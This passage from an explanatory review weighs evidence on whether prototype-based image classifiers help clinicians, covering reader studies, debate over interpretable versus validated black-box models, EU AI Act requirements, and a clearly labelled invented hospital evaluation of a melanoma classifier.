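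When the advice was wrong, physicians' accuracy was 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with comparison images, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians accepted advice with boxes more quickly whether it was right or wrong, so part of the boxes' advantage may come from physicians checking the advice less.

For each X-ray, some physicians received right advice and others received wrong advice, so the drop of about 60 to 70 points between the two reflects the advice and not the difficulty of the case. Medical training clearly did not protect these readers, though it seemed to protect the physicians in the skin experiment. Low initial accuracy may have hidden the harm there. Many participants in the skin experiment also had to record their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, whereas the X-ray readers only looked at the image first.

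Radiologists picked the boxes and comparison images by hand, so the experiment did not involve a real prototype classifier. Boxes worked better than comparison images when the advice was right, but no group saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment does not show that either was better than the advice alone. ProtoPNet's usual display combines the two kinds of explanation by marking a region in both the input image and the comparison image.

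### Telling a right prediction from a wrong one

Many evaluations of image explanations use simpler tasks that need no medical experts. Later studies have borrowed two of these tasks from HIVE, a 2022 framework. In the agreement task, people see an explanation and judge whether the model's prediction is correct. In the distinction task, they see explanations for several possible answers and choose the answer they think is correct.

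Tomczyk and colleagues adapted both tasks for a pilot study of IsoPartFormer, their model that processes each part of an image in isolation. They asked 33 people to judge bird photographs without telling them the species names. The study used four kinds of explanation, including Grad-CAM, a post-hoc heat map. Each person did three trials for each combination of explanation and task, and the models were wrong in about half of the trials.

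The first two columns of the table come from the distinction task, in which people chose among four species. The second column measures simulatability, or how often people chose the same species as the model. The other two columns come from the agreement task. "Judged correctness" is the average of the rates at which people recognised right predictions and rejected wrong ones.

| Explanation | Chose the true species | Chose the model's answer | Judged correctness | Accepted wrong predictions |
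|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 51.5% | 53.4% | 59.2% |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 40.4% | 38.4% | 64.6% | 42.9% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% | 54.7% | 56.0% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% | 50.8% | 76.0% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |

IsoPartFormer did best at helping people find the right species and predict the model's choice. But its lead over Grad-CAM and ProtoViT in finding the right species could easily be due to chance. Its lead over PDiscoFormer was significant (*p* = 0.02), though Tomczyk and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons.

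The agreement task is closer to what a doctor has to do with a single recommendation. IsoPartFormer's result on this task was barely distinguishable from guessing, with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 63%, and people accepted most of its wrong predictions. The heat map's result was better, although the confidence intervals overlap.

IsoPartFormer was by far the most faithful of the part-based models in the tests of its computation, but this did not ensure that people could spot its mistakes. One reason may be that an accurate explanation of a wrong decision shows real similarities to the wrong class. To someone who doesn't know birds, these can look as sensible as the similarities behind a right decision. An ornithologist might notice that the model had not used a decisive marking, but the study did not recruit experts.

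People also did better, relative to guessing, when the display let them compare the evidence for several species. This suggests testing a medical display that shows the evidence for the two leading diagnoses side by side. The two tasks differ in other ways, so the pilot can't show that the comparison itself helped.

### Anticipating a driving agent's failures

Prototypes can also explain an agent, a program that chooses one action after another. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a simulated racing car. They added a layer to a fully trained agent that compares its embedding of the current situation with one prototype for each type of action, such as accelerating or braking. The similarity scores determine the action. An algorithm selects each prototype from real situations in the agent's earlier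 driving. The agent scored as well with this layer as without it.

The user study split 50 people into two groups of 25. One group saw the prototypes, while the other read that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Both groups then rated how likely the car was to drive safely in 20 situations. Ten were familiar situations in which it drove safely, and ten involved new road types or obstacles that caused it to fail.

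Both groups rated the familiar situations similarly. In the unfamiliar ones, the group with prototypes gave more accurate ratings, while the other group tended to overestimate the car's safety. Vamshi and Yang present the distributions of ratings but no averages or significance tests, so the size and reliability of the difference are unclear.

The design allows other explanations for this result. Every familiar situation was safe and every unfamiliar one was unsafe, so people could do well by distrusting the car whenever the road looked different from the prototypes. That rule is useful, and prototypes may be a good way to convey what a model has learned. But the study can't show whether people could distinguish unfamiliar situations the car would handle from those where it would fail. The mention of "millions of simulations" may also have made the second group more confident. A better control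 group would read the same text and see random scenes from the car's training.

### Why the results differ

The results of these studies differ partly because they compared different things. The driving study compared showing prototypes with showing no explanation, and found an apparent benefit. Nicolson and colleagues made the same comparison with the prediction visible in both conditions, and found a small average change that may be due to chance. The X-ray experiment compared two explanations, and the one based on prototypes did worse. These results are compatible, because prototypes can be better than no explanation and still be worse than a box that shows where to look.

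The model's accuracy relative to its users matters just as much. When the model is much more accurate, anything that makes people follow it will raise their accuracy. The fetal ultrasound model had an average error of 9.4 days, compared with 14.3 for clinicians who saw its explanations. The skin-cancer model was right in 83.3% of cases, compared with 75.8% for the lay people it assisted. People and model together did not outperform the model alone in either study. To do more than make people follow the model, explanations would have to reduce over-reliance without increasing under-reliance by as much, which neither experiment showed.

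Expertise explains some of the remaining variation, but less than the contrast between lay people and physicians suggests. Xu and colleagues gave the two groups different tasks, and the X-ray readers followed wrong advice even though most were radiologists. It might also matter whether people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. When Xu and colleagues varied the order, final accuracy was about the same, but more people tended to defer to the AI when they saw its answer first.

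None of these factors explains why ten clinicians with similar jobs responded so differently to the same images and explanations. Their familiarity with the format and the way each of them estimates age by eye might both contribute. Nicolson and colleagues found that participants used a wide variety of image features. Training people to read the explanations, then testing them again after some months of use, would show whether the differences persist.

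These studies also did not test whether it matters to users that the examples are the real basis of the prediction. The skin experiment used retrieved images that had played no part in the decision, and the X-ray experiment used images that radiologists had picked. A direct test would show two groups of clinicians the same predictions from one prototype classifier. One group would also see the training cases that produced the predictions, and the other would see cases that look just as similar but that the model did not use. If the first group were better at catching the model's mistakes, the test would show that faithful examples help the people who make the decisions. If the groups did equally well, built-in explanations would have to be justified by other uses, such as finding and removing faulty prototypes before the model is used in a clinic.

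## Judging whether the evidence supports safety-critical use

Researchers disagree about how much an explanation should count when a hospital decides whether to use a classifier. Rudin wants interpretable models to replace black boxes, which are models too complicated or too secret for anyone to follow. Others would focus on proving that the classifier works, whether or not anyone can follow it.

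### The argument for interpretable models

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation of a black box has to be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. An explanation can predict the black box's answers well and still give the wrong reasons for them. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal history correlate with race and could produce the same pattern.

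Complexity also causes data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. On data from one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and the number of past offences were as accurate as COMPAS.

Rudin doubts that accuracy usually requires a black box. She argues that a limited dataset often allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and that a large, varied set of models probably includes one that people can understand. Proto-RSet is based on the same idea. She also cites her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, it could find and correct problems in the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

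These examples mostly involve named quantities, such as age, and the argument is weaker for images. An interpretable model is likely but not certain to exist, and a builder still has to find it. Rudin offers ProtoPNet as evidence that interpretable image models can exist, but her objection to post-hoc explanations also applies to ProtoPNet's misleading boxes.

### The argument for validation

Doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. *"Just" accuracy?* favours explanations, but it describes the philosopher Alex John London's view that opaque decisions are common in medicine and that accuracy backed by evidence matters most. On this view, a hospital should ask for good trials on the right patients, and an explanation is optional.

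*To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can also do harm by making wrong predictions harder to recognise. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2021 paper by Ghassemi and colleagues, who accept that explanations can help people study a model as a whole. They doubt that explanations help with an individual patient, because users often can't tell whether an explanation is sensible and fall back on intuition.

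Cinà and colleagues argue that whether a doctor can judge an explanation depends on the data. If an explanation attributes a prediction to a patient's glucose level, a doctor can judge whether that makes sense. But if it highlights a kidney in a scan, the doctor can't tell whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. By this reasoning, a prototype made of steroid levels is much easier to judge than one that represents an image patch.

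They also reject the comparison with drugs. Hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines, because someone has to understand how the machines can fail. They see no need to choose between explanation and validation. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from the patients doctors treat in practice, so it helps to have explanations that can reveal an implausible model before a trial begins.

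Validation can miss a fault that the training and test images share. Rudin describes a chest X-ray network that responded to the word "portable", which was printed on the image and identified the type of machine. Testing it on X-rays with the same label would not have revealed the problem. But she adds that "even an explainable model", meaning a black box with a post-hoc explanation, would have exposed it. The need to find such faults is therefore a reason to examine a model closely, but a weaker reason to prefer prototypes. Prototypes can also miss them, as the stop signs with yellow squares showed.

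The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Cinà and colleagues say that explanations cannot replace thorough testing. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* warns specifically against explaining black boxes after the fact, which Rudin also opposes. The remaining questions depend on the particular classifier: how much accuracy the interpretable design sacrifices, whether its explanations are faithful, and whether they help anyone catch mistakes.

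### What medical studies have tested

There is little evidence of this kind in medical imaging. Le and colleagues examined 101 studies closely, 26 of which had prototype explanations. Only four of those 26 test whether the explanations are faithful. Most of the other 22 show a few hand-picked images, check whether heat maps overlap with lesions that experts marked, or report scores for the prototypes themselves.

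Other safety evidence is just as scarce. Four of the 26 studies report results on data from a source not used in training. Of all 101 studies, four have models that detect or reject unfamiliar inputs.

For classification and segmentation, which together make up nearly nine tenths of the literature, Le and colleagues kept only studies with a new prototype design, which would exclude independent evaluations of existing designs. These counts therefore describe how inventors test their own models, and the field as a whole may have done somewhat better.

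Le and colleagues recommend evaluating explanations at five levels:

1. **From branch to prediction.** If the model also has a branch that bypasses the prototypes, how much does the prediction change when the prototype branch is off?
2. **From region to prototype.** Does the similarity score fall when the marked region is removed?
3. **From prototype to prediction.** Does the prediction change when the prototype is removed?
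4. **From prototype to clinical concept.** Do experts find that the prototype shows something medically meaningful?
5. **From explanation to clinician.** Do clinicians decide better with the explanation than with the prediction alone?

A prototype that responds to exactly the region shown but barely affects the answer passes at the second level and fails at the third.

Four studies test faithfulness, one at the second level and three at the third, so none covers both. Nicolson and colleagues' fetal ultrasound study is the only one at the fifth level. One other study tested its explanations with only two people, a medical student and a non-expert.

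The second level needs a stricter pass mark than the question implies. In the isolation audit, most models' scores fell when the marked region disappeared, but most of the evidence remained. An assessor should therefore record how much the score falls. The five levels concern only the explanation, so the builder has to separately test accuracy on new patients, stability and the handling of unfamiliar images.

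### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes AI safety components in medical devices. None of the three articles most relevant here requires a particular type of model.

*Article 13*, as published by the European Commission, requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Deployers are the organisations that use the system, such as hospitals. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must supply instructions that state its purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A black-box model with good documentation could meet these requirements.

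The instructions must also be correct. If a provider writes that a box marks the area responsible for the diagnosis, but its own tests show that most of the evidence remains when that area is blanked out, the statement would be hard to defend under Article 13. A built-in explanation can therefore create a legal problem that a model without one would not have.

Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, and overrule or stop it. Prototypes might help with interpretation, but reader studies give little reason to expect that they reduce over-reliance.

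Oversight can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. In *Who's really in the loop?* (*The Lancet*, 2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often turn human review of medical AI into "superficial reviews and cursory approvals". Showing a doctor ten prototypes won't help if the doctor has only a few seconds to look at them.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page lists adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool the model) and tampering with the training data or the model among the attacks providers should guard against. Prototype networks are vulnerable to both, and manipulation can affect their explanations as well as their answers.

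These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them, mainly because the technical standards were not ready. The law firm Cooley gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A product on the market before its date does not have to meet the new duties unless its design changes significantly. A builder who plans to retrain the backbone or replace the prototypes later should check whether that would count as a significant change.

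Rudin had proposed two stricter rules, neither of which is in the three articles. The stronger would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Any builder can follow the weaker rule voluntarily.

US regulators have not required interpretable models. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* reported in 2021 that a substantial proportion of the AI medical devices cleared or approved by the Food and Drug Administration used black-box models.

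### Testing an invented classifier

Suppose a company has built a prototype network that flags possible melanomas in photographs of skin lesions. The network has 20 prototypes, each projected onto a real training patch, and no branch that bypasses them. A hospital tests it on 4,000 lesions from two other clinics, 400 of them melanomas. The hospital also trains a black-box model with the same backbone, data and computing budget, as Le and colleagues recommend, and sets both models to raise the same number of false alarms.

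Before testing, the hospital writes down what it would count as a failure. All the limits and results in the table are invented.

| Claim | Test | Fails if | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is accurate on new patients | Lesions from the two other clinics | The 95% confidence interval for melanomas detected reaches below 80% | 352 of 400 (88%), interval 84% to 91% | Pass |
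| Prototypes cost little accuracy | Comparison with the black box | The interval includes more than 5 extra misses per 100 melanomas | 3 extra misses, interval 0.1 to 5.9 | Test more cases, or show that doctors benefit |
| The prototypes produce the answer | Remove each prototype in turn | The score changes by a different amount from the one displayed | The amounts match | Pass |
| The marked region produces the score | Blank out the region | More than 25% of its evidence remains | 70% remains | Remove the boxes and show whole images |
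| The prototypes show signs of disease | Dermatologists view each prototype's ten best matches | Any prototype shows something else | Two of 20 show ink on the skin | Correct the images, retrain and repeat every test |
| Dermatologists see the likeness | Mix the model's matches with expert-chosen and random pairs | Acceptance is closer to random pairs than to expert pairs | Random 30%, model 60%, expert 80% | Pass |
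| The model refuses unfamiliar images | 200 photographs of burns, nails and blurred skin | It classifies more than 5% | It classifies 31% | Add a separate image check |
| The output is stable | Photograph 300 lesions with a second camera | More than 2% of answers or 10% of best matches change | 1% of answers, 20% of best matches | Show several prototypes |
| Doctors decide better | Reader study with both models | Doctors find fewer melanomas than with the black box | 357 of 400, compared with 364 | Do not use the model to advise doctors |

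The model passes the third test because its prediction is a weighted sum, but it fails the fourth. If the company had tested only the link between prototypes and predictions, it could have called the explanations faithful while showing doctors the wrong part of the image.

### Comparing it with the black box

The black box detects 364 of the 400 melanomas, 12 more than the prototype network. Of the melanomas that only one model detects, the black box finds 24 and the prototype network finds 12. The true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 6 per 100. If the observed difference of 3 per 100 held in a larger test, the hospital would need about 860 melanomas to rule out that the prototype network misses more than 5 extra per 100. Models are often called "equally accurate" only because the test was too small to detect a difference.

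Comparing a prototype model with a black box built on the same backbone shows how much accuracy the model loses by using prototypes. A hospital should also compare it with the best black box it could buy, because that is the realistic alternative for its patients.

A less accurate model could still be the better choice if doctors corrected more of its mistakes. Suppose doctors who see only the black box's answer catch 20% of the melanomas it misses and wrongly dismiss 2% of those it finds. These effects cancel out, so the doctors find 364 melanomas, the same number as the black box alone. With the prototype network and its explanations, they catch 25% of the melanomas it misses and again dismiss 2% of those it finds, but their total is only 357. To match the black box, they would have to catch about 40% of the prototype network's misses, twice the rate they achieved with the black box. No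 reader study has yet shown such a large effect from prototypes.

On these figures, the hospital should choose the black box, but the ink marks could change that choice. Surgeons sometimes draw on a suspicious lesion before they remove it, so ink can be a clue to melanoma. The black box learned from the same photographs and may use the ink too. If the two outside clinics also draw on suspicious lesions, testing on their images would not have revealed this reliance on ink.

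The hospital therefore has to remove the ink from the images, retrain both models and compare them again. Suppose each now detects 350 of the 400 melanomas. Rudin's stronger proposal would then rule out the black box. Someone who cares only about validated accuracy would have no preference based on the models alone, and would compare how doctors perform with each. At the same rates as before, doctors would catch 12.5 of the 50 missed melanomas with the prototype network and 10 with the black box. The hospital would need a very large reader study to confirm such a small benefit.

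The clearer benefit in this example is finding the ink by looking at 20 prototypes. This check takes only minutes, so the company can repeat it after every retraining. The hospital can get the same benefit without using a prototype network on patients. It can train one on the same images, look for faults in its prototypes, and then test the black box for each fault found. The black box may use a clue that the prototype network doesn't, so it would still need its own tests with altered images.
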